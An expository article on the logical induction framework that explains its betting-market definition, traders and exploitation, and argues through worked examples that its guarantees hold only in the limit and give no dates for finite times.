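# Logical induction: what its guarantees in the limit do and do not say about finite times

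## What a logical inductor is

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it cannot yet prove or refute. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the theory, which treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices at which others may bet. A reasoner is a logical inductor if it satisfies the logical induction criterion, which requires that no efficient betting strategy can win an unlimited amount from it while risking only a limited amount.

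Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can pass this test, and that passing it implies a long list of good properties. All of these properties concern what happens eventually, as the reasoner keeps thinking forever. What they imply about any particular moment is far less clear and depends on the exact wording of the definition.

### Uncertainty about what already follows

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things already known. For example, few people know whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, but the definition of pi determines the answer, and anyone unsure of it could compute the digit without gathering more evidence. Uncertainty about a hidden coin toss is different, because no amount of thinking will reveal how the coin fell.

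Someone who has not worked out the digit would sensibly put the chance of a 7 at about 10%, since there are ten digits and nothing obvious favours one of them. But this breaks a law of ordinary probability theory, that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1+1=2" implies that it is a 7, because anything implies a mathematical truth. The claim that the digit is a 7 must then be at least as probable as "1+1=2", so its probability is 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applied to the negation gives the claim a probability of 0. The 10% estimate is wrong in both cases, and the only way to learn whether 0 or 1 is correct is to compute the digit. A reasoner who obeys the laws of probability must therefore in effect already know every theorem.

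Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Later writers, including the philosopher Ian Hacking, proposed suspending the law about implications until the reasoner has proved the implication. That removes the conflict but doesn't determine what the probability should be before the reasoner finds the proof.

Logical induction starts from a classical argument for the laws of probability, the Dutch book argument of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by the reasoner's own probabilities but together guarantee the reasoner a loss. Probabilities that break the laws are open to a Dutch book, so the argument concludes that a rational reasoner obeys the laws. But the argument also makes it irrational to be uncertain about a mathematical fact that someone else could compute. A bookmaker who has computed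 a digit of pi can take money with certainty from anyone who gives each possible value a probability of 10%, and the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that one such fact is enough. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the logical induction criterion as a weakening of the demand that there be no Dutch book. Under this criterion, the bookmaker has limited computing power, and a single win no longer counts against the reasoner.

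### Deductive process, market and trader

The definition needs a source of established truths, called a deductive process. This is a computable procedure that releases sentences of a formal language day by day, much as a community of mathematicians might add machine-checked proofs to a public database. Dₙ is the finite set of all sentences released through day n, so it contains every earlier set. In the standard example from the 2016 paper, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The definition doesn't require the process to be quick, so even a simple theorem may not appear until day 3 million.

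The theory models the reasoner as a market, which is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Pₙ(φ), the price of the sentence φ on day n, is a fraction between 0 and 1 and is also the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a probability of 75% is a price of 75 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a large spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day, in which the reasoner fills in the nth column on day n. Writing the numbers down separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out with more effort. For example, most people know at once that "1+1+1+1 is even" is true, but with sixteen ones they have to stop and count.

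A trader is a strategy for trading against the market. Each day it issues a rule that takes the prices up to and including that day's and returns the quantity of shares to buy for each sentence it trades, with negative quantities for sales. The market must accept every order, however large, at the listed price.

A trader can make money without any view on which sentences are true. One trader in the 2016 paper compares the price of a sentence φ with the price of "not not φ", which is true exactly when φ is. If φ is cheaper by d dollars, the trader buys d shares of φ and sells d shares of "not not φ". With prices of 40 and 60 cents, d is 0.2, so the trader pays 8 cents and receives 12. The payouts on the two holdings cancel whether φ is true or false, so the trader keeps 4 cents.

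### What a trader's holdings are worth

The value of most trades depends on facts that nobody has established, so the theory assigns a trader's holdings a value in each of many possible situations, called worlds. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it respects the logical connectives (for example, "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true) and makes every sentence in Dₙ true.

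Plausibility is a deliberately low standard. A plausible world may contain mathematical contradictions, as long as they can't be detected from the logical connectives and the released sentences alone. For example, a world in which the 87,653rd digit of pi is both a 7 and a 3 stays plausible until the deductive process releases something that rules this out. The standard has to be low because a limited reasoner can check a finite list of truth values against a finite set of released sentences, but has no general way to check consistency with everything the axioms imply.

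If qᵢ(φ) is the number of shares of φ that a trader buys on day i, and W(φ) is 1 or 0 according to whether φ is true in the world W, then the trader's net worth in W after day n is

Vₙ(W) = the sum, over all days i up to n and all sentences φ, of qᵢ(φ) × (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)).

Each share thus contributes its value in W minus its price. The 2016 paper gives an example of one day's trading. The market prices "1+1=2" at 90 cents, "1+1≠2" at 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of "1+1=2", sells three of "1+1≠2" and sells one of Goldbach's conjecture, at a net cost of $2.47. In a world where 1+1 is 2, the trader is 53 cents ahead if Goldbach's conjecture holds and $1.53 ahead if it fails. Until the deductive process releases "1+1=2", there are also plausible worlds in which that sentence is false, and in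 the worst of them the trader is $6.47 behind. Once the sentence is released, those worlds are no longer plausible and their losses no longer count.

### Exploitation and the criterion

A trader exploits a market if Vₙ(W), over all days n and all worlds W plausible on day n, is bounded below but not above. That is, the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed amount, while its possible gains are unbounded.

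The central example in the 2016 paper is a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever. A trader buys one share every day. Let t be the first day on which the deductive process has released the sentence, and suppose that nothing released earlier settles it. Before day t, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, where every share is worthless, so after n days the trader could lose n × 50 cents. The possible loss is largest on day t − 1, when it reaches (t − 1) × 50 cents. On day t, those worlds stop being plausible. From then on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader's net worth after n days is n × 50 cents, and it grows by 50 cents a day without limit. The figures for a proof that arrives on day 100 are as follows.

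| Day | Total paid | Net worth if "1+1=2" is false | Net worth if "1+1=2" is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 50 | $25.00 | −$25.00 | $25.00 |
| 99 | $49.50 | −$49.50 | $49.50 |
| 100 | $50.00 | no longer plausible | $50.00 |
| 1,000 | $500.00 | no longer plausible | $500.00 |
| 1,000,000 | $500,000.00 | no longer plausible | $500,000.00 |

The trader can lose at most $49.50 and its possible gains have no upper bound, so it exploits the market. If the proof came later, the trader would risk more, but still a finite amount. If the axioms neither proved nor refuted the sentence, the possible loss would grow by 50 cents a day forever, along with the possible gain, so the same strategy would not count as exploitation.

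A trader can exploit a market even if none of the trader's shares ever pays out. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once the deductive process has released "φ or ψ", at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares together are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. A trader could therefore exploit a market that kept offering those prices.

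A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A logical inductor is any market that satisfies the criterion. Infinitely many logical inductors exist, and their prices on any given day can differ widely.

This definition rules out unlimited profit from limited risk but permits any finite profit. Suppose that the market in the example keeps "1+1=2" at 50 cents for a million days and then moves to $1 for good. The trader is $500,000 ahead at that point and gains nothing more, because each further share costs exactly what it is worth. This record does not violate the criterion, so a logical inductor can be badly wrong for any finite number of days. A tiny error, however, can violate the criterion if it recurs for ever, even at ever longer intervals. Suppose instead that the market prices the sentence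 at $1 on almost every day but at 99 cents on days 10, 100, 1,000 and every later power of ten. A trader that buys one share on each of those days gains a cent each time. Its winnings are only 6 cents on day 1,000,000 and 9 cents on day 1,000,000,000, but they grow without limit, so this market fails the test.

If a trader's possible losses are bounded, its possible gains against a logical inductor are bounded too, but the criterion sets no common limit for all traders. The bound may be $10 for one trader and $10 billion for another, and the definition does not specify either figure.

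### Why the traders face two restrictions

The criterion rules out exploitation only by traders whose orders vary continuously with the prices and whose rules a computer can produce efficiently. Without these restrictions, no computable market for arithmetic could satisfy the criterion.

Continuity is needed because some sentences are about the market itself. A language rich enough to describe computer programs can express a sentence χ that is true if and only if its own price on day n is below 50 cents. If the market lists χ at 40 cents, χ is true, and a buyer gains 60 cents a share. If the market lists it at 50 cents or more, χ is false, and a seller keeps the whole price. A trader who bought one share below 50 cents and sold one share otherwise would therefore gain at least 50 cents at any price. There is a sentence like this for every day, so the trader could repeat this forever, keeping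 its risk small by waiting for the deductive process to settle each bet before making the next.

A continuous rule cannot jump from buying to selling, so if it buys at one price and sells at another, it must make no trade at some price between them. For example, a rule might buy a full share at any price up to 49 cents, sell a full share at any price from 51 cents up, and change linearly in between. This rule makes no trade at exactly 50 cents, so if the market lists χ at that price, nobody makes money from the paradox. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction as finite precision, meaning that a trader sees the prices, but a small enough shift in them makes no real difference to its behaviour.

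The restriction does little to limit the traders. They may build their rules from prices and fractions using addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two quantities, and a form of division that never divides by zero. These operations let them approximate any sharp threshold with a steep slope. The proofs in the 2016 paper use this method to turn simple but discontinuous strategies into permissible ones.

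Continuity alone would not protect the market from a trader with unlimited time. The market is computable, so the trader could run the market's program to find the price of χ on day n in advance, then place a fixed order to buy or sell one share accordingly. A fixed order does not vary with the price, so it is trivially continuous. This trader too would gain at least 50 cents on every bet, whatever the market did.

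The restriction to efficiently computable traders rules this out. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can produce its rule for day n in time polynomial in n. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains polynomial time as a number of steps proportional to a polynomial function of the size of the input, and contrasts it with exponential time. On day 100, a trader allowed n² steps has 10,000 of them, whereas 2ⁿ steps would be more than 10³⁰. A market can avoid losing to any such trader by spending more time computing its prices than any of them has. A logical inductor for arithmetic therefore cannot compute its prices in polynomial time, because a permitted trader could then compute them in advance and win.

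Limiting traders to polynomial time is convenient, but the theory does not depend on it. "Logical Induction" (2016) uses this limit because polynomial-time procedures combine into further polynomial-time procedures, which simplifies the proofs. A stricter limit, such as n² steps, would produce inductors that run faster but detect fewer patterns.

### Existence, and what a "day" is

Garrabrant and colleagues' main theorem is that for every deductive process, there is a computable market that satisfies the criterion relative to that process. This is not obvious, because there are infinitely many efficiently computable traders, each trading on a different kind of error, and a single list of prices must prevent all of them from exploiting the market. The market can even have only finitely many non-zero prices on each day, so a reasoner could write them all out. The proof constructs such a market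 with an explicit algorithm, LIA.

The theorem makes no assumption about the subject matter. The algorithm forms probabilities about arithmetic when attached to a prover for Peano arithmetic, and about sets when attached to a prover for set theory. It has no access to what the sentences mean in either case. It receives only a stream of reports, such as that sentence 8,517 is false, or that at least one of sentences 92,305 and 19,666 is true.

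The theorem establishes that the prices are computable only in the weakest sense, which is that a single mechanical procedure yields the prices for any day n after finitely many steps. Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors are not for practical use.

The word "day" can therefore mislead, because day n is the nth step in a sequence of belief states and has no fixed length. Neither the criterion nor the existence theorem limits the computation in a single step, and the amount may grow very quickly from one step to the next. For example, the standard deductive process finds every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. Doing this by brute force in a language with 50 symbols means examining about 10¹⁷ strings on day 10, and each further day multiplies the work by 50. The market's own calculations require additional computation.

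The post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, on the research site Alignment Forum, contains a short theorem that shows how loosely days are tied to anything else. Keeping only the days numbered 2^(2^n) of any logical inductor (days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on), and thinning out the deductive process in the same way, produces a market that even exponential-time traders cannot exploit. If an exponential-time trader could exploit the thinned market, it could be turned into a polynomial-time trader that exploits the original one by making no trades on the omitted days. The remaining days have such large numbers in the original market that a number of steps polynomial in the day number is enough for everything the exponential-time trader needs to do. The converse does not hold, because prices can behave perfectly on the days 2^(2^n) while the prices in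 between never converge.

The thinned market leaves out most of the original market's days and keeps the prices on the remaining days unchanged and in the same order. Its fifth day is day 4,294,967,296 of the original. A theorem that guarantees accuracy "on day n" therefore refers to a position in a sequence, and how long it takes to reach day n depends on how much computation each position requires.

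## What the criterion guarantees, and what "eventually" means in each guarantee

Garrabrant and colleagues derive several dozen theorems about a market's prices from the requirement that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. They group the theorems by subject, under twelve headings that include calibration, logical relationships and self-trust. A reader who wants to know what a theorem implies about a particular day needs to group them instead by what "eventually" means in each. Some theorems are about the price of one sentence as the days pass, while others are about an infinite list of sentences and the price of the nth sentence on day n. The theorems about bias and calibration mostly guarantee only that low bias or good calibration keeps recurring, with no limit on the time between occurrences. All the theorems assume that the axioms behind the deductive process are consistent.

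### One sentence as the days pass

The most basic theorem is that the price of every sentence φ converges to a limit, written P∞(φ). This means that for every sentence φ and every tolerance ε above zero, there is a day N after which the price of φ stays within ε of P∞(φ).

The proof that prices converge is a betting argument. Suppose the price of some sentence never settled, and both fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy a share each time the price was low and sell it each time the price was high, earning at least 20 cents per cycle whether or not the sentence is true. If it traded in batches of ten shares, then a hundred, then a thousand, it would profit on every completed batch, but its possible losses would grow without limit and it would not count as exploiting the market. The trader in the full proof therefore never holds more than one share.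 Its risk stays below $1 while its winnings grow without limit, so no logical inductor can have such a price.

This argument rules out only infinitely many swings. The criterion permits any finite loss, so a price may swing across the same 20-cent range a million times before it settles.

The limiting prices also form a coherent probability distribution. Every theorem has a limiting price of $1, every refutable sentence has a limiting price of $0, and if φ and ψ exclude each other, the limiting price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their limiting prices. It follows that if φ provably implies ψ, the limiting price of ψ is at least that of φ, although a limited reasoner has to break this law at finite times.

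To prove that the price of every theorem converges to $1, Garrabrant and colleagues suppose that some theorem's limiting price is lower. By some day s, the price has nearly settled and the deductive process has released the theorem. A trader that waits until day s and then buys one share every day makes a sure profit each time. The trader's program contains the number s. Nobody needs to know s, because the criterion covers every efficiently computable trader, including the one with the right number in its program. The proof therefore works without an estimate of s, so it gives no information about when the price settles.

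Coherence in the limit is a weak property on its own. A program that prices every sentence at $0 and raises each one to $1 when it finds a proof gets every theorem right in the limit, although it never predicts a theorem before proving it. Abram Demski published an algorithm in 2012 that already achieved full coherence in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program that outputs a single number on input 7. A reasoner could be 100% sure that the output is 0 and also 100% sure that it is 1 until it finished running the program, and still be coherent in the limit.

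If a sentence is independent of the axioms, meaning that they neither prove nor refute it, the non-dogmatism theorem guarantees that its limiting price is strictly between $0 and $1. To see why the price cannot converge to 0, consider a trader with $1 that buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. These purchases cost less than $1 in total. If the price kept falling towards 0, the trader would accumulate an unlimited number of shares. Because the axioms never refute the sentence, there is always a plausible world in which it is true and every share is worth $1. The trader's possible gains would therefore have no upper bound, even though no share ever pays out.

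Garrabrant and colleagues point out in their 2017 abridgement that a reasoner with beliefs of this kind can easily update them coherently if it later accepts the sentence as a new axiom. A stronger version of the theorem covers infinite sets of axioms. If a program can list the axioms and they are consistent with the original theory, the limiting probability that they are all true is above 0.

There is even a formula for how far from the extremes the limit must stay. If the axioms do not refute φ, then

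P∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ)),

where κ(φ) is the length in bits of the shortest input that makes a fixed universal computer print φ, and C is a positive constant. For a sentence with κ = 100, the limiting price is at least C times about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The theorem establishes that one C works for all sentences but does not give its value. The formula also applies only to the limit, so the price on a given day may be exactly 0.

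Because of non-dogmatism, a logical inductor can approach certainty about every instance of a general claim without approaching certainty about the claim itself. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms can't prove this in general. They can prove it for each input separately, because a record of the program running on that input is a proof. The price of each instance therefore approaches $1, but the limiting price of the general claim stays below $1 because the claim has no proof. The philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that confidence in a general claim should approach certainty as a reasoner checks all its instances. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method with a coherent limit can always do this.

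None of these theorems constrains the price of a given sentence on a given day. Convergence is pointwise, so the day N depends on the sentence as well as the tolerance, and the theorems don't specify how. No single day works for all sentences. LIA, the algorithm in the 2016 paper, assigns non-zero prices to only finitely many sentences each day, so on every day it prices infinitely many theorems at 0.

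### The nth sentence on day n

Garrabrant and colleagues regard timely learning as the main attraction of their theory. The central theorem, provability induction, applies to any efficiently computable sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …. The theorems must be easy to write down but can be arbitrarily hard to prove. The price of φₙ on day n tends to $1 as n grows. For such a sequence of refutable sentences, the price tends to $0.

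For example, let φₙ be the sentence "on input n, the slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Writing φₙ down takes almost no time, even if running the program on input n takes longer than the age of the universe. Provability induction implies that, for large enough n, a logical inductor prices φₙ near $1 by day n, without waiting for the program to finish.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the relationship between the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced striking formulas, often without proof, and Hardy tried to verify them. In their version, Hardy verifies enough of the claims to start trusting later ones whose proofs are still far beyond him. In the analogy, the theorem guarantees that Hardy comes to trust Ramanujan, but it doesn't specify how many claims he has to check first.

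The 2016 paper defines the general idea as follows. A market assigns the probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on to the sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on in a timely manner if

for every ε > 0, there is a day N such that for all n > N, |Pₙ(φₙ) − pₙ| < ε.

In provability induction, every pₙ is 1. If the tolerance ε is one cent, the definition requires a day N after which the market always prices that day's theorem above 99 cents. This is more than convergence requires, because the same N must work for every later sentence on the list, each on its own day. But Garrabrant and colleagues note that "there are no requirements on how large N gets as a function of ε", and that convergence may therefore take a very long time.

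"Timely" thus means ahead of the proofs, not soon. Suppose the deductive process releases the nth theorem on day 2ⁿ. If N is 100 for a tolerance of one cent, the market prices theorem 101 above 99 cents on day 101, while the proof arrives on day 2¹⁰¹, about 2.5 × 10³⁰. If N is ten million, the deductive process releases the first 23 theorems before the prices have to be accurate, and millions of later theorems may have badly wrong prices on their own days. From theorem 10,000,001 onwards, each price is within a cent of correct on the theorem's own day, far ahead of the proof, so this market also assigns the correct probabilities in a timely manner.

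Checking the nth sentence on day n is an arbitrary choice, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge. It makes little difference because any list that a program can write down quickly contains other such lists. For example, the list φ₁, φ₄, φ₉, …, which keeps only the sentences with square numbers, is also efficiently computable, so provability induction implies that the price of sentence n² on day n tends to $1. The same argument works with 2n, 10n³ + 3 or any other polynomial in place of n².

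The guarantee also holds for prices checked after day n. By the persistence of knowledge theorem, if the limiting prices of the sentences on a list follow an efficiently computable pattern, the price of the nth sentence stays close to that pattern from day n onward, with an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. So the price of sentence n on day n² also tends to $1.

A market that can deal with a million sentences by day 1,000 may still learn slowly, because each list has its own N, and the N for the list of squares may be far larger than the N for the original list. The argument shows that once the market has picked up a pattern, it applies the pattern to more and more sentences per day, but the argument does not establish when the market picks up the pattern.

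### Provability induction as a betting argument

The proof of provability induction shows why the theorem contains no dates. Suppose that the price of the nth theorem on day n does not tend to $1. Then there is some gap ε such that on infinitely many days, that day's theorem costs less than 1 − ε. A trader can take advantage of this with a simple routine:

1. Wait for a day on which that day's theorem costs less than 1 − ε, and buy one share of it.
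2. Buy nothing more until the deductive process has released enough for the share to be worth $1 in every plausible world.
3. Start again.

The trader never holds more than one unsettled share, so it never risks more than $1. Each share is in a theorem, so it eventually pays out and brings a profit of more than ε. After each payout, there is another day with a low price. The trader therefore completes infinitely many rounds, and its winnings grow without limit. No trader can do this against a logical inductor, so the price must tend to $1.

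Waiting for the payout keeps the risk bounded. If the deductive process released the nth theorem on day 2ⁿ and the price stayed at 90 cents, a trader that bought a share in a new theorem every day would hold 1,014 unsettled shares on day 1,024. If nothing released so far bears on those unsettled theorems, some plausible world makes them all false, and in that world the trader is more than $900 behind. This possible loss would keep growing, so the trader would not exploit the market, even though every share would eventually pay more than it cost.

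The patient trader is safer but takes longer to profit. The table below shows its earnings in the same market, where the price of the nth theorem on day n stays at 90 cents.

| Purchase | Day of purchase | Day of payout | Total profit after payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | $0.10 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | $0.20 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | $0.30 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | $0.40 |
| 5 | 65,536 | 2^65536 | $0.50 |

On day 1 the trader buys a share in theorem 1, which pays out on day 2. It then buys a share in theorem 2, which pays out on day 4, and so on. The fifth share pays out on day 2^65536, a number with 19,729 digits, and brings the trader's total profit to 50 cents. To make a dollar the trader needs ten purchases, and the tenth pays out on a day whose number is a tower of ten 2s, each the exponent of the one below.

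If the market keeps its price at 90 cents forever, the trader's profit grows without bound and the market fails the criterion. If the market corrects the price after day 2^65536, the trader has gained 50 cents, but the error does not violate the criterion, because changing prices on finitely many days does not affect whether a market is a logical inductor. The proof therefore shows that the error must eventually end, but does not show when.

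Garrabrant and colleagues say in a footnote that they chose this trader to make the proof easy, and that a cleverer one could exploit low prices on theorems faster. The table therefore doesn't estimate how long a real logical inductor would take to learn the pattern. Trading more doesn't help. A trader that bought 1,000 shares in each round would make $500 by day 2^65536, but it would risk a thousand times as much and wait just as long. A faster trader would need a better way to limit its risk than waiting for each proof.

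The trader in the full proof is, if anything, slower than the one in the table. Its orders must vary continuously with the price, so it buys only a fraction of a share when the price is slightly too low. It must also compute its orders in polynomial time, but checking whether the deductive process has settled a sentence may take much longer. On day n, the trader therefore spends at most n steps on each check. If a check doesn't finish, the trader treats the sentence as unsettled and tries again on later days, so it may detect a payout long after it occurs. This slowness doesn't affect the proof, which requires only that there be infinitely many rounds.

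### Relationships and frequencies

Provability induction covers lists in which every sentence is a theorem or every sentence is refutable, but most interesting lists are mixed. For example, the slow program outputs 0 on some inputs and 1 or 2 on others, and there may be no quick way to tell which. For mixed lists, the 2016 paper has theorems about how prices relate to one another.

If, for every n, the axioms prove that exactly one of several sentences is true, then the sum of those sentences' prices on day n tends to $1 as n grows. For example, if the market prices "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" at 50, 40 and 30 cents, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and will owe exactly $1 whatever the output turns out to be. The trader keeps 20 cents per round, so a logical inductor can't go on making errors of this size forever.

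Garrabrant and colleagues generalise this result to any linear inequalities between truth values, provided that a program can write them down quickly. They give the example of groups of seven sentences in which exactly three are true, though it is hard to tell which. A logical inductor eventually assigns the seven sentences in each group probabilities that add up to about 3.

These theorems constrain the sum of the prices but don't determine the individual prices. Prices of 98, 1 and 1 cents for the three possible outputs satisfy the constraint exactly, even if the output is 2, which is priced at 1 cent. So even someone who knew that day N had passed could not infer from the constraint that any one sentence's price was close to its truth value.

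A theorem on pseudorandom frequencies covers prices for sentences whose truth nobody can predict. The standard example in the 2016 paper uses the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, to pick out digits of pi that are far too distant to compute. The nth sentence claims that the digit at position Ack(n, n) is a 7. Each sentence can be proved or refuted, but not in any reasonable time. A sensible probability is 10%, and the theorem implies that a logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n tends to 10% as n grows, provided that the sentences look random to it.

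The condition has a precise meaning. A weighting gives each day i a number wᵢ between 0 and 1, with an infinite total, and so picks out an endless part of the list. Let Tᵢ be 1 if the ith sentence is provable and 0 if it is refutable. The list is pseudorandom with frequency p if

(the sum of wᵢ × Tᵢ over all i up to n) ÷ (the sum of wᵢ over all i up to n)

tends to p for every weighting that an efficient program can produce, including weightings that vary continuously with the market's own prices. In other words, there is no efficient way to select a part of the list in which true sentences are more or less common than elsewhere. Whether the distant digits of pi have this property is an assumption in the example.

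The proof resembles the one for provability induction. If the price kept falling to 5 cents when the frequency was 10%, a trader could buy at 5 cents, lose the 5 cents nine times out of ten and gain 95 cents the tenth time, for an average profit of 5 cents a share. Again, the trader keeps at most one share unsettled at a time. This proof adds another source of delay, because the 10% frequency holds only in the limit. The first million shares the trader buys might all be worthless without contradicting the assumption. Its losses would be finite, and it would recover them at some unspecified later time.

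So after day N, the price of the nth sentence on day n is close to 10 cents. The sentence is either true or false, so this price is about 10 or 90 cents away from its truth value. Convergence ensures that the price eventually moves from 10 cents to $0 or $1, but this guarantee again includes no date.

The preemptive learning theorem relates the price of the nth sentence on day n to its prices on later days. Suppose that for every large n, the price of the nth sentence reaches at least 80 cents on day n or later. Then its price on day n can fall short of 80 cents only by an amount that tends to zero as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues summarise this by saying that if a logical inductor is going to learn a pattern eventually, it learns it in a timely manner. The theorem rules out a permanent lag between day n and the day on which the nth price becomes reasonable, but it doesn't shorten the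 initial period in which the prices on day n are unreasonable.

The consistency theorems show that a guarantee of this kind can also be easy to obtain. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor's price for "no proof of a contradiction from the axioms has f(n) symbols or fewer" tends to $1 on day n. The same is true for the axioms of another consistent theory, even a stronger one. Garrabrant and colleagues call these two results unimpressive on their own, because a program that assumes every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction would satisfy them too. Unlike that program, a logical inductor also comes to assign low probability to the consistency of inconsistent theories in a timely manner, provided that a program can list those theories efficiently. This holds even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

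### Guarantees that hold only infinitely often

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims it considers 80% likely turn out to be true. For logical inductors, the general calibration result, called recurring calibration, is weaker than timely learning. It applies when there are infinitely many days on which the market prices that day's sentence between two values a and b. If the proportion of true sentences on those days approaches a limit, the limit lies between a and b. If the proportion never settles, it still comes arbitrarily close to some value between a and b infinitely often.

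Calibration is also easy to fake. A forecaster whose "80%" claims have come true too rarely can repair its record by assigning 80% to a few claims that it knows to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger theorem, recurring unbiasedness, about the average difference between price and truth. With weights wᵢ and truth values Tᵢ as before, the bias after day n is

Bₙ = (the sum of wᵢ × (Pᵢ(φᵢ) − Tᵢ) over all i up to n) ÷ (the sum of wᵢ over all i up to n).

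With all weights equal to 1, this is the average price minus the proportion of true sentences. Other weightings examine parts of the record, such as the days on which the price was above 50 cents. The theorem applies to every efficiently computable list of sentences that the axioms can decide, and to every weighting that an efficient program can produce from the prices. It states that

for every ε > 0 and every day N, there is a later day n such that |Bₙ| < ε.

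The definition of "timely manner" requires the error to stay small after some day. This theorem guarantees only that the bias is small on infinitely many days, and the bias may be large on all the days in between. If the bias converges, though, its limit must be 0, so it eventually stays small.

Garrabrant and colleagues use a sequence they call "clusters" to show why they could not simply remove this weakness. Its sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in a block claims that the same very distant digit of pi is even, and each block concerns a different digit. A reasoner that can't predict these digits should price every sentence at 50 cents.

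The tenth block contains a billion sentences, and the nine blocks before it contain about 111 million combined. If the digit for the tenth block is even, at least 90% of all the sentences so far are true at the end of that block, and the reasoner has priced each of them at 50 cents. The eleventh block contains ten billion sentences. If its digit is odd, at most 10% of all the sentences so far are true at the end of that block. The bias goes from −40 percentage points or lower to +40 or higher, and it will keep swinging like this as long as even and odd digits both keep turning up.

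As the proportion of true sentences moves from one extreme to the other, it must pass through 50%, and on that day the bias is zero. In the eleventh block, this happens after roughly a billion days, and the bias then grows steadily for the remaining nine billion or so. It is within ten percentage points of zero on fewer than one in ten of the days in that block. This is consistent with recurring unbiasedness because the bias keeps returning to zero, at intervals that grow about tenfold with each block.

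The reasoner's price of 50 cents was the best available for each sentence in this example. Its record looks terrible because a billion sentences that share one digit amount to a single coin toss. A refined version of the theorem on pseudorandom frequencies covers this case. It tests for randomness only with weightings that put limited total weight on any stretch of days spent waiting for an earlier sentence to be settled, so a huge block no longer counts as many separate trials. If the distant digits are unpredictable by this test, the market's price for the nth sentence of "clusters" on day n tends to 50 cents. An observer who judged the market by its calibration on this sequence on a randomly chosen day would usually reach the wrong conclusion.

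The same wording also permits bad records caused by bad prices. Recurring unbiasedness alone does not distinguish a sensible price of 50 cents on an unlucky block from a price with no basis. Garrabrant and colleagues write that the prices on day n might be "pure guesswork" on badly behaved sequences, where the proportion of true sentences never settles and no efficient program can predict the swings.

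The guarantee is stronger when the market gets good feedback. If the weighting selects days so far apart that an efficient program can find out whether each selected sentence was true before the next selected day, the bias on those days converges to 0, even if the proportion of true sentences never settles. For "clusters", the selected days must be extraordinarily far apart, because each gap has to leave enough time to compute a distant digit.

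Even then, the guarantee applies to an average. A market that prices one true sentence at 30 cents and one false sentence at 70 cents has no bias over the pair, although both prices are on the wrong side of 50 cents. Over a long record, a single absurd price barely changes the average, so the bias can be zero on day n whatever price the market gives that day's sentence.

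## Why no algorithm can say when the probabilities have settled

Changing a market's prices on finitely many days does not affect whether it is a logical inductor. A trader can gain or lose only a finite amount on those days, and if its later orders depend on the original prices, its program can store them. The criterion alone therefore does not determine when the prices become accurate. A specific market, such as LIA attached to a prover for Peano arithmetic, has one price for each sentence on each day. Each sentence's price converges, so for any chosen margin there is a day from which the price stays within that margin of its limit. However, no algorithm can find such a day for every sentence.

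A program may be able to determine when the probabilities of some sentences have settled, but no program can do this for every sentence. A commenter whom others call Alex gave the argument in the discussion of *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, an Alignment Forum post. The argument applies to LIA, to every other computable logical inductor, and to many markets that are not logical inductors.

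### From a settling rule to a test for theorems

For any logical inductor for Peano arithmetic, a settling day for a sentence φ is a day from which the price of φ stays within 25 cents of its limit, P∞(φ). A settling rule is a program that takes any sentence, always finishes, and returns a settling day for that sentence. The rule may return any settling day, however late.

Suppose that a settling rule exists. Anyone could then combine it with the market's own program to test a sentence φ:

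1. Run the rule on φ to get a day s.
2. Run the market's program to get the price of φ on day s.
3. Answer "yes" if the price is above 50 cents, and "no" otherwise.

If φ is a theorem, its limiting price is $1, so its price on day s is at least 75 cents and the test answers "yes". If φ is refutable, its limiting price is $0, so its price on day s is at most 25 cents and the test answers "no". The test always finishes, because both programs do, and it answers "yes" on every provable sentence and "no" on every refutable one. Alex points out in a comment that no program can do all of this.

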